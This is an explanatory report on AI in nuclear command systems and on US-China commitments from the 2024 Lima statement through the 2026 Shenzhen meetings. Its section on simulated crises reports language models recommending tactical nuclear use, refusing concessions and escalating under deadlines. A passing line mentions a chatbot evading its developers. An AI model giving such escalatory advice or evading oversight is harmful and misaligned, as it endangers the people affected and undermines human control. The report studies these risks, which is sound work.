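# Whether US-China relations could support a new agreement limiting AI in nuclear weapons systems

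## What does AI do in nuclear command systems, and what could an agreement limit?

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, computers, communications and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. The American system developed during the Cold War, and the Pentagon is now replacing its ageing parts. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, so Beijing can install current technology faster, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner for the Institute for Security and Technology. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here software that learns from data to classify, predict or write, is among the technologies available to both countries. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision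 to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement concerns one step in a long process, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software can be used at almost every step between a sensor's first reading and a launch. Whether Washington and Beijing could agree on anything further is mostly a political question, but it is also a technical one, because two governments cannot limit a use of AI that neither has described.

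### From sensor to launch

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, lists them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction, which covers carrying out an order or calling it off. These functions are ongoing, so a single warning is easier to follow as six steps: sensing, assessing, advising the leader, deciding, sending the order and executing it. In practice the steps overlap. Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 200 separate systems on the American side, and most of them also serve conventional forces.

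Infrared satellites first detect a missile by the hot exhaust it gives off while its engines burn. Ground radars and airborne detectors also track it. Together, these sensors produce more data than a crew can watch. AI could sort the data and flag unusual activity sooner, which would in principle give people more time to respond. Numerous nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report by Su, Wan and colleagues. The researchers saw no direct link yet between AI and the more advanced warning networks that some of those states appear to be building.

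Assessors then combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports to judge whether an attack is under way and how large it is. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do much of this combining, for example by telling real warheads from decoys. An assessment can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, describe the hope that AI will make both errors rarer, while Su and colleagues worry that heavier reliance on it may make both more common. Much depends on the training data, and there the worry seems better founded, because such a system learns from many examples and nobody has examples of a nuclear missile attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the same point about rare events in *AI and International Stability* (2021), and added that badly trained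 systems can do well in the laboratory and then fail abruptly when conditions change.

Decision-support software helps advise the leader by sorting warning data, making predictions or recommending actions, while a person makes the decision. In a simplified example from Saltini and colleagues, a satellite reports a new launch, decision-support software works out the missile's path and likely effect, and targeting software re-ranks the possible targets for a reply. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, AI's role in the United States will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision support. AI could also enter nuclear assessments less visibly. Shanahan points out that American federal agencies are already piloting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and that a summary written with one could end up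 in an assessment without being labelled. He wants the government to require disclosure of any such use.

Very few people can order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can, while in India the authority belongs to a political council under the prime minister. The time they have to decide depends first on how far the attacking missile must travel. A ballistic missile averaging 6 kilometres a second would take about 28 minutes to cover 10,000 kilometres, roughly the distance between the American and Chinese interiors. A missile fired from a submarine closer in would arrive much sooner. Detection and assessment use up part of that time. If the leader wants to launch on warning, which means firing back while the attacker's missiles are still in the air, the order must also go out well before they land. Shanahan says the whole decision process in such a case would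 take "mere minutes", though he notes that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

Other published figures are scattered and vary by source. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, who said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before the enemy's weapons landed. They also report a claim by an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister that in May 2025 his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Pakistani figure concerns neighbours, but it still shows why speed appeals to military planners. AI outside the command system can add to the pressure. If software made it possible to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, a state that feared for its retaliatory forces would have more reason to launch on warning.

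Once the leader has decided, the order has to reach the forces, and they have to know that it is authentic. An enemy will presumably be jamming or bombing the network by then. AI could reroute messages around the damage faster than human operators can, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses networks that repair themselves after an attack. This use looks fairly benign, since it helps an order given by a human to arrive and may reassure a government that it need not fire early.

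Execution is the launch and flight of the weapon. AI could improve guidance or choose a path past missile defences. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand is an older form of automation at this stage, and such a system needs no modern AI. Schwartz and Horowitz use it as their example of a machine that would help ensure retaliation after a first strike had crippled the command system. A human has to switch the system on, but makes that decision in advance, without knowing what the attack will look like.

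How much of this exists today is disputed. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it highly likely that integration was already under way. Part of their evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let American government laboratories and nuclear security officials test their models. That is weak evidence, because testing a chatbot is very different from connecting it to a command network. But Shanahan himself quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of intent. The two sides probably mean different things by "directly".

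### What "humans decide" leaves open

A government could follow the Lima statement and still let AI shape a president's decision about using nuclear weapons. For example, its software might detect a launch, rate it as 97 per cent likely to be an attack, and show the president three options with one ranked first. If the president picks that option, a human has made the decision, but nearly everything he knew about the situation came from a machine. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues more generally that using AI in the decision process creates new risks even if neither side hands over control of the weapons. Researchers at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observe that governments have found it easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own. They place the risk in how military organisations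 absorb the technology.

An agreement could use broader wording, such as the 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the sensors and assessment that come before a decision, and "executing" covers the launch that follows it. But the 2022 text does not mention AI, and Shanahan notes that the US State Department removed similar language from its draft declaration on military AI before publication. Governments also do not agree on what human control means. It may mean that a person must approve each step (a human "in the loop"), or that a person watches the machine and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

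People do not reliably catch a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people overlook problems the system failed to flag and act on its wrong advice. It cites similar results from AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The effect varies in size with the task, the design of the display and whether the user is accountable for the result.

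The usual example is from the night of 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre of the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe the word "launch" flashing on the screen and the siren sounding. Petrov judged the alarm false and, instead of passing the warning straight up the chain of command, waited for corroboration that never came. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

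Petrov showed that a person can resist automation bias, but we cannot infer from his case how often other officers would. He could ask whether any other source confirmed the satellite warning because it reached him separately from other data. If software merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, the officer may get only one confident assessment, with nothing to check it against. Su and colleagues describe a slower form of this danger, in which operators come to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own independent judgement.

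However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing participants from the US Military Academy with the general public, found that the military group had a better calibrated view of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study presents this as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, and concludes that training can reduce the problem. That is encouraging for crews and staff officers, but the president, who makes the decision in the American system, is a civilian politician who may have had very little such training. Researchers also recommend slow, deliberate thinking, but a leader trying to launch on warning has hardly any time for it.

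### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect almost never happens. A worked example with invented figures illustrates this.

Take a classifier that examines 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as odd heat signatures or unexplained radar tracks, and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them as an attack. That gives one false alarm a year. Let the chance of a real attack be 1 in 10,000 a year, and let the system detect 99 per cent of attacks. The expected number of real alarms a year is then 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099. The chance that any given alarm is real is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

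0.000099 ÷ (1 + 0.000099) ≈ 0.000099, or about 1 in 10,000.

An alarm in this example is almost certainly false, but an officer who hears that the system is "99.99 per cent accurate" may well conclude that it is almost certainly genuine. The table shows what happens when the figures change.

| Invented case | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
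| Starting figures | 1 | 0.000099 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Classifier makes a hundred times fewer false alarms | 0.01 | 0.000099 | about 1 in 100 |
| Original classifier, plus an independent radar that confirms 99% of attacks and 1 in 1,000 false alarms | 0.001 | 0.000098 | about 1 in 11 |

A hundredfold improvement in the software still leaves 99 alarms in 100 false. Adding a second sensor of ordinary quality does more than that to reduce the share of false alarms, because the two sensors fail for different reasons. For example, sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from a satellite but not from a radar. Much of this benefit disappears if one AI model processes both data streams, or if separate models were trained on the same flawed data.

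The chance of attack is not fixed. In a grave crisis it might be a hundred times higher, and then about one in 100 alarms in the original case would be real. The same crisis would make an alarm more believable and give the leader less time to check it. Engineers could make the classifier more cautious about raising alarms, but it would then miss more attacks, and Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing a stealthy strike is one of the things driving states towards more automation. Nobody can measure the true figures. The 99 per cent detection rate in particular would have to come from simulations, because there are no real attacks to test it on.

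### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Recent experiments have studied only chatbots, which are very different from warning classifiers. The findings are relevant to the advice a leader might receive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, that were described to them in words without numbers. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more violent one and told only that side.

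In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's less severe, though already extreme, choice to all-out war.

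GPT-5.2 was much more likely to cross the tactical threshold in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it crossed the threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. With one, it crossed the threshold in every game and won three quarters of them. This is perhaps the most important result for command systems, as it suggests that a model which seems restrained in testing might give very different advice when time is running out. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios.

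There are good reasons not to read the 95 per cent as a forecast. It comes from only 21 games, the states were fictional and drawn loosely from the early Cold War, and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable. The rules also favoured escalation, since the side that escalated further each turn gained territory and a large enough lead ended the game. Conceding was therefore a losing move almost by definition, which makes it less surprising that no model tried it.

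*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a simpler design, had less alarming results. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 multiple-choice scenarios written with the help of international relations experts. Varying the country and the framing, and asking each question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

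Part of the gap between the two studies arises because each game in Payne's tournament gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns and 31 separate choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it at least once. Much of the gap remains, and the likeliest explanations are the scoring rules and the build-up of hostility over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The two versions may behave differently, but the set-up seems more likely to account for most of the difference in results.

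Inconsistency is a bigger problem than the average results for using such models as advisers. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when advising the United States. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

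Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single multiple-choice question leaves out private messages, consultation with allies and requests for more information, which make up much of what happens in a crisis. They had no human answers to compare with, so we don't know whether a panel of generals would have been steadier. Neither study tested a model connected to a real command system, working with classified data, or advising an experienced staff that could argue back. Payne remarks that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments show only that general-purpose models can recommend nuclear threats quite readily, and that small changes in the question can change the recommendation.

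### Four things a limit could cover

The narrowest limit would apply to the launch decision. An agreement could forbid any system that starts a nuclear launch without a human order given at the time. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of this decision, so the principle is hardly controversial. The limit would be valuable for the words "at the time", which would rule out an automatic retaliation system that a leader switches on in advance. A bare promise of human control might still allow such a system.

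A limit could also cover launch recommendations. Software might then show the leader sensor data, and perhaps the plans that officers have prepared, but it could not propose nuclear use or rank one nuclear option above another. The experiments with language models and the research on automation bias both support such a limit. However, it is hard to define what counts as a recommendation. A program that lists three options in order of estimated casualties makes a recommendation, even if its designers call it something else, and so does a staff paper that an officer wrote with a chatbot's help.

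Warning and assessment are harder to regulate because AI might help there. If it can reduce false alarms, a complete ban would make everyone less safe. A sensible rule would require that people see the separate sensor readings as well as the combined assessment, that at least two independent kinds of sensor confirm an attack before the warning reaches the leader, and that no single AI model process data from both. The false-alarm arithmetic suggests that this independence would help more than a better classifier. A weaker rule would only commit each side to testing its warning software against known false alarms, such as the one in 1983.

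Finally, a limit could cover AI attacks on the other side's command network. Each government would restrict what it does to its rival's systems but remain free to run its own as it likes. Such an attack might be a cyber operation that corrupts the data from which a warning system learns or, in Shanahan's example, a faked recording of a leader's voice during a crisis. It might also use AI-guided conventional weapons. One of the Indian strikes of May 2025 hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres, and Su and colleagues report that it raised fears of nuclear escalation. Conventional and nuclear forces share many networks, so an attack meant to blind an army could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The overlap may well grow, because the Pentagon's 2022 plan for linking all its forces includes nuclear command among its five lines of effort, according to *AI Researchers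 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). To keep a promise not to attack the rival's nuclear command, each military would have to know which networks are part of that command, and Su and colleagues describe the structure of these systems as opaque.

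## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

Washington and Beijing have publicly agreed on only the narrowest of the four possible limits, and only in a loose form. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Over the next two years, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and promised to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Donald Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced that Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement on military AI. Neither government has published a text of that agreement, and none of these outcomes is a treaty.

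| Outcome | Who made it public | Form | Names nuclear weapons? | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 16 November 2024 | Both governments, separately | Matching sentences in two written summaries | Yes | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, assessment, advice and launch; a definition of control |
| AI outcome of the Beijing summit, May 2026 | China | A spokesman's answer at a press briefing | No | Government talks on AI | Military uses; a date and an agenda |
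| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments, separately | American fact sheet and Chinese account | No | Exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI | Military uses |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, separately | American fact sheet and Chinese account | No | Warnings about AI incidents | A definition of an incident; a starting date |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026 | Bessent, on 20 November | Oral, in a television interview | No | Human involvement in major military actions | A text; definitions of "major" and "involved" |
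| Shenzhen declaration, 19 November 2026 | The United States, China and Russia | Joint written text | Yes | Avoiding nuclear war; a dialogue on nuclear risks | AI, according to published accounts; a timetable |

The only joint document is the Shenzhen declaration, and published accounts of it do not mention AI. The most specific claim about military AI is based on a television interview.

### The Lima statement

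After a summit, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. The Lima statement is one sentence in each government's readout. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints this beside the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English version, which has the same words except that the presidents "stressed" the need.

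Neither sentence mentions AI, but both appear in a paragraph about AI, so the intended meaning is fairly clear. Xinhua, the state news agency, made it explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which gives control to humans "instead of AI". The grammar of the Chinese-language readout, by the Xinhua reporters 韩墨 and 杨依军, is ambiguous. It could mean that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should keep to an existing decision that humans control the weapons' use. The official English version supports the first reading. The ambiguity hardly matters in a summary of a meeting, but the drafters of a treaty would have to remove it.

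According to the next sentence of the American readout, the two leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout has no such sentence in either language, which is a larger difference. Beijing may have agreed with the statement but seen no reason to publish it. Still, the point about nuclear weapons was the only one on military AI that both governments put in writing in 2024, so we should be cautious about the broader agreement that Bessent described in 2026.

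Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the same day that the two countries had never made such a statement together and had not reached this agreement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, a year earlier (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to begin.

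Sullivan also distinguished nuclear risk reduction from arms control. Arms control deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices meant to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. He described the Lima statement as risk reduction. That description may have made the statement easier for China to accept, since Beijing had long resisted talks about its arsenal and had declined to join a similar pledge in Seoul that September. When reporters asked about further steps, Sullivan would not predict any.

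The two governments had done little preparatory work. They had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report, said those talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. Separate talks on nuclear arms had already stalled.

The statement also covers only one of the six steps from sensor to launch. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published by the Singapore international relations school RSIS, likewise points out that the two presidents did not address the use of AI inside the command system.

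### Political statements and binding agreements

The Lima statement is a political commitment, so it declares the two governments' intention but places no legal duty on them. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) noted within a week that the statement was not binding and might never lead to a formal agreement.

A treaty, by contrast, is defined by the Vienna Convention of 1969 as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A government that breaks a treaty violates a legal obligation, and a serious violation may entitle the other party to suspend its own obligations. A government must normally follow the treaty's withdrawal procedure to leave. To ratify a treaty, the US president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, although presidents also make binding executive agreements without that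 vote. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, shows how detailed a treaty can be. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, set out how to count them and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

An unwritten promise can still be binding. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to a spoken assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given to Denmark. A court would ask whether the government meant to bind itself, and the Lima wording gives little sign of that. Affirming "the need" for something states a shared view but does not commit either government to act or refrain from acting. The sentence also does not provide for inspections, set a duration or include a way to settle disputes.

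Leaders can make political commitments quickly, without a legislative vote, and on subjects where neither military would accept inspectors. These commitments can also influence behaviour, because a government that breaks a public promise loses credibility and gives its rival an excuse to do the same. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that the Lima statement reduced fears that a major nuclear power might automate launch decisions and showed that an agreement on the subject was possible, which may be the more important effect.

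The main weakness is that a new government can let a political commitment lapse without doing anything. Biden had nine weeks left in office when he met Xi in Lima. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not". If Trump's officials stopped mentioning the Lima statement, without renouncing it, China could cite only a readout on an archived website and its own summary of the conversation.

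### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The official AI talks lapsed after the change of administration. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no talks had followed by early May 2026.

Trump then visited Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but contains nothing about AI. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), in which the American broadcaster NPR compared the two governments' announcements item by item, does not cover AI either.

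China announced the agreement on AI at a Foreign Ministry daily briefing on 19 May. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said, in answer to a question, that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting the technology and governing it better. Xinhua's report does not mention nuclear weapons, military uses or a date for the first meeting.

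The White House may have left AI out simply because its fact sheet was meant to advertise business deals to American workers and farmers. Xi's September summit in Washington supported the Chinese account. On 25 September the White House issued another fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. It announced a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November 2026. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents.

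The fact sheet describes the dialogue as already established, while the governments had only agreed to establish the channel. Bessent still described the channel as work in progress on 10 November, and there is no public sign that it was operating by late November. InfoCom, a Greek news site, noted in September 2026 that the White House had not given a starting date or explained which incidents would justify a message and what information each side would share. It is unclear whether a false alarm in a nuclear warning system would count as an incident.

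The new name adds to the uncertainty. "Super intelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. Trump uses it for AI in general because, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use the new term for "the applicable emerging technologies", but it doesn't specify which ones. China calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. If the two governments ever wrote a limit on AI in nuclear command systems, they would have to make sure it covered ordinary warning classifiers, which aren't superintelligent in the usual sense.

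The American and Chinese accounts of what was agreed in September largely agree about the new arrangements, although the Americans listed a dialogue and a channel while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, and that the Chinese readout also included an AI dialogue in November. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

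CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* presents the demand that AI develop under human control as Xi's own, and the American fact sheet does not include it among the outcomes. Xi's phrase is also much broader than the Lima sentence. It could refer to a chatbot that evades its developers as well as to a missile force, so it would be a mistake to count it as a renewal of Lima.

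The September fact sheet mentions nuclear weapons twice, neither time in connection with AI. Trump and Xi agreed that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, and Trump "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations" with Russia and China. The fact sheet names only Trump on arms control, whereas it generally names both leaders or both countries when it claims an agreement. The two leaders also endorsed "strategic stability", a term nuclear specialists use for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. Here it seems to describe the relationship as a whole, since the fact sheet bases it on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

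### Did the exchange due by November take place?

The Korea Times suggested in September that the next exchange would be the meeting between Trump and Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent seemed to confirm this in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on the same speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

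Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which met the deadline if their conversation counts as the promised exchange. If the promise was for a meeting of officials with an agenda, no public evidence shows that one had taken place by late November. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not name any heads of delegation for AI talks or describe any comparison of testing methods.

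The Geneva round of 2024 left a much fuller record. The next day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry named the officials who had led the meeting and listed the ministries and agencies that had attended, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The two governments could have met privately in 2026, but judging by the public record, the leaders' conversation probably served as the November exchange, and the technical work Bessent described had not yet begun.

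### What came out of Shenzhen

The understanding on military AI became public the day after the meeting, when Bessent described it in an interview with the American business channel CNBC. He worded it in three slightly different ways, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

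Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these sentences. He did say the leaders had discussed how to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, but Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) presents this as a separate subject. Calling the understanding a nuclear agreement is therefore inaccurate, even though a nuclear strike would presumably count as a major military action.

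Trump's own remarks were more general. Frudd (2026) writes in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, that Trump announced at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The newspaper asked the White House for more detail on the agreement but had received no reply by publication.

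The Chinese version is even vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account that Rediff (2026) quotes alongside Bessent's words. This is a proposal to cooperate, and it does not mention military operations. A few days after the talks, VOA, the US government's broadcaster, found that none of the written statements released afterward mentioned the understanding.

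Bessent's account could still be true. He had just returned from Shenzhen and had been explaining the SI Dialogue in public, so he was well placed to know what the leaders discussed. After the Beijing summit, only the Chinese government mentioned an AI dialogue, and four months later the White House announced one. But the same summit also gives a reason for caution, because NPR found that the White House had announced at least $17 billion a year in Chinese farm purchases, a figure Beijing had not confirmed a week later. Trump and Xi probably agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge of military AI. Bessent's exact wording is weak evidence of anything more specific, since he was speaking on television and gave three versions.

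The Shenzhen declaration has a much clearer status because Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released it as a joint text after their meeting on 19 November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same statement about nuclear war in 1985, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022.

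The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiations to reduce nuclear arsenals, which China has consistently refused to hold with the other two powers. Most of the other reported provisions concern fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the immunity of state officials from international courts. Putin conceded that the text set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, so the three presidents' declaration is a purely political commitment.

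Neither that report nor the Chinese account, City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, mentions AI. The promised dialogue could still cover AI, because false warnings and hurried decisions are nuclear risks. At the meeting, Xi called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, which might provide an opening. But none of the three governments has said AI will be on the agenda, and a three-way forum would include Russia, which was not part of the Lima statement.

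### Does the Shenzhen understanding widen Lima or blur it?

If Bessent reported it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of military action than the Lima statement, which could matter for nuclear safety. For example, software controlling conventional missiles might order a strike on an air base that also destroyed a nearby nuclear command post. The Lima statement would not apply, because nobody had decided to use a nuclear weapon, but a rule requiring a person to take part in launching any major operation would, at least if both sides regarded the strike as major.

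Bessent's wording sets a lower standard, however. Under the Lima statement, humans must have "control" over the decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". A technician who loads the data, or an officer who switches on a system and watches it choose targets, is involved without controlling the decision. The phrase "military decisions that SI makes" even suggests that the machine may decide while a person takes some part in the process. Bessent was speaking off the cuff and may not have intended the difference, but a lawyer could defend a heavily automated system much more easily under "involved" than under "control".

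His three versions also differ in scope. The first covers "any" military decision, which taken literally would include ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles because no sailor could react in time. Neither navy seems likely to give those up, and the other two versions cover only "major" actions or operations, so the narrower rule is probably the intended one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions qualify, how much human participation is enough and how anyone would monitor compliance.

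Both governments would surely call nuclear use major, but borderline cases are harder to classify, and several are dangerous. For example, an AI-run cyber operation that corrupted a rival's satellite warning data would involve no troops and perhaps no visible damage. The country running the operation might classify it as intelligence work, while the country that lost its warning data might believe that a first strike was coming.

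Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He supported the understanding between Trump and Xi, but pointed out that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Without them, it is hard to decide what "major" should include.

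The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement, but its standard is less clear. This is still a gain for conventional forces, because there was no agreed principle before and diplomats can refine even a vague one. For nuclear weapons, it adds nothing as long as the Lima statement remains in force. It could do harm if officials began to cite Shenzhen instead of Lima, because the weaker wording would then apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the two are related, which depends partly on whether the Trump administration still considers itself committed to what Biden affirmed.

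### Has Trump reaffirmed the Lima statement in writing?

As of late November 2026, there was no publicly known joint text in which Trump repeats the Lima sentence. Before the Beijing summit, two think tanks had urged him to repeat it. Chatham House wrote that Trump and Xi could reaffirm the commitment and perhaps go further, and CNAS recommended starting with nuclear weapons. The American fact sheets of May and September did not mention the subject.

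The Shenzhen declaration was perhaps the best opportunity to repeat the thirteen words from Lima, since the three leaders were already reaffirming an older sentence about nuclear war. Washington and Beijing would not have had to draft anything new. Putin's presence may explain the omission, because Russia would have had to accept a commitment it had not helped to write. Alternatively, no delegation may have proposed including the words. The published accounts do not establish the reason.

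In May 2026, however, the administration reaffirmed in writing the US policy of keeping a human in the loop, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It did so in its national report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where members assess how well they are carrying out their obligations. The report covers only US policy, so it does not commit China to anything, and Washington could change the policy without consulting Beijing.

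Congress has also endorsed a version of the principle. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In the Lima statement, Biden and Xi addressed the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not how people carry out the order afterwards. The United States has its own written policy on that later step but no agreement with China.

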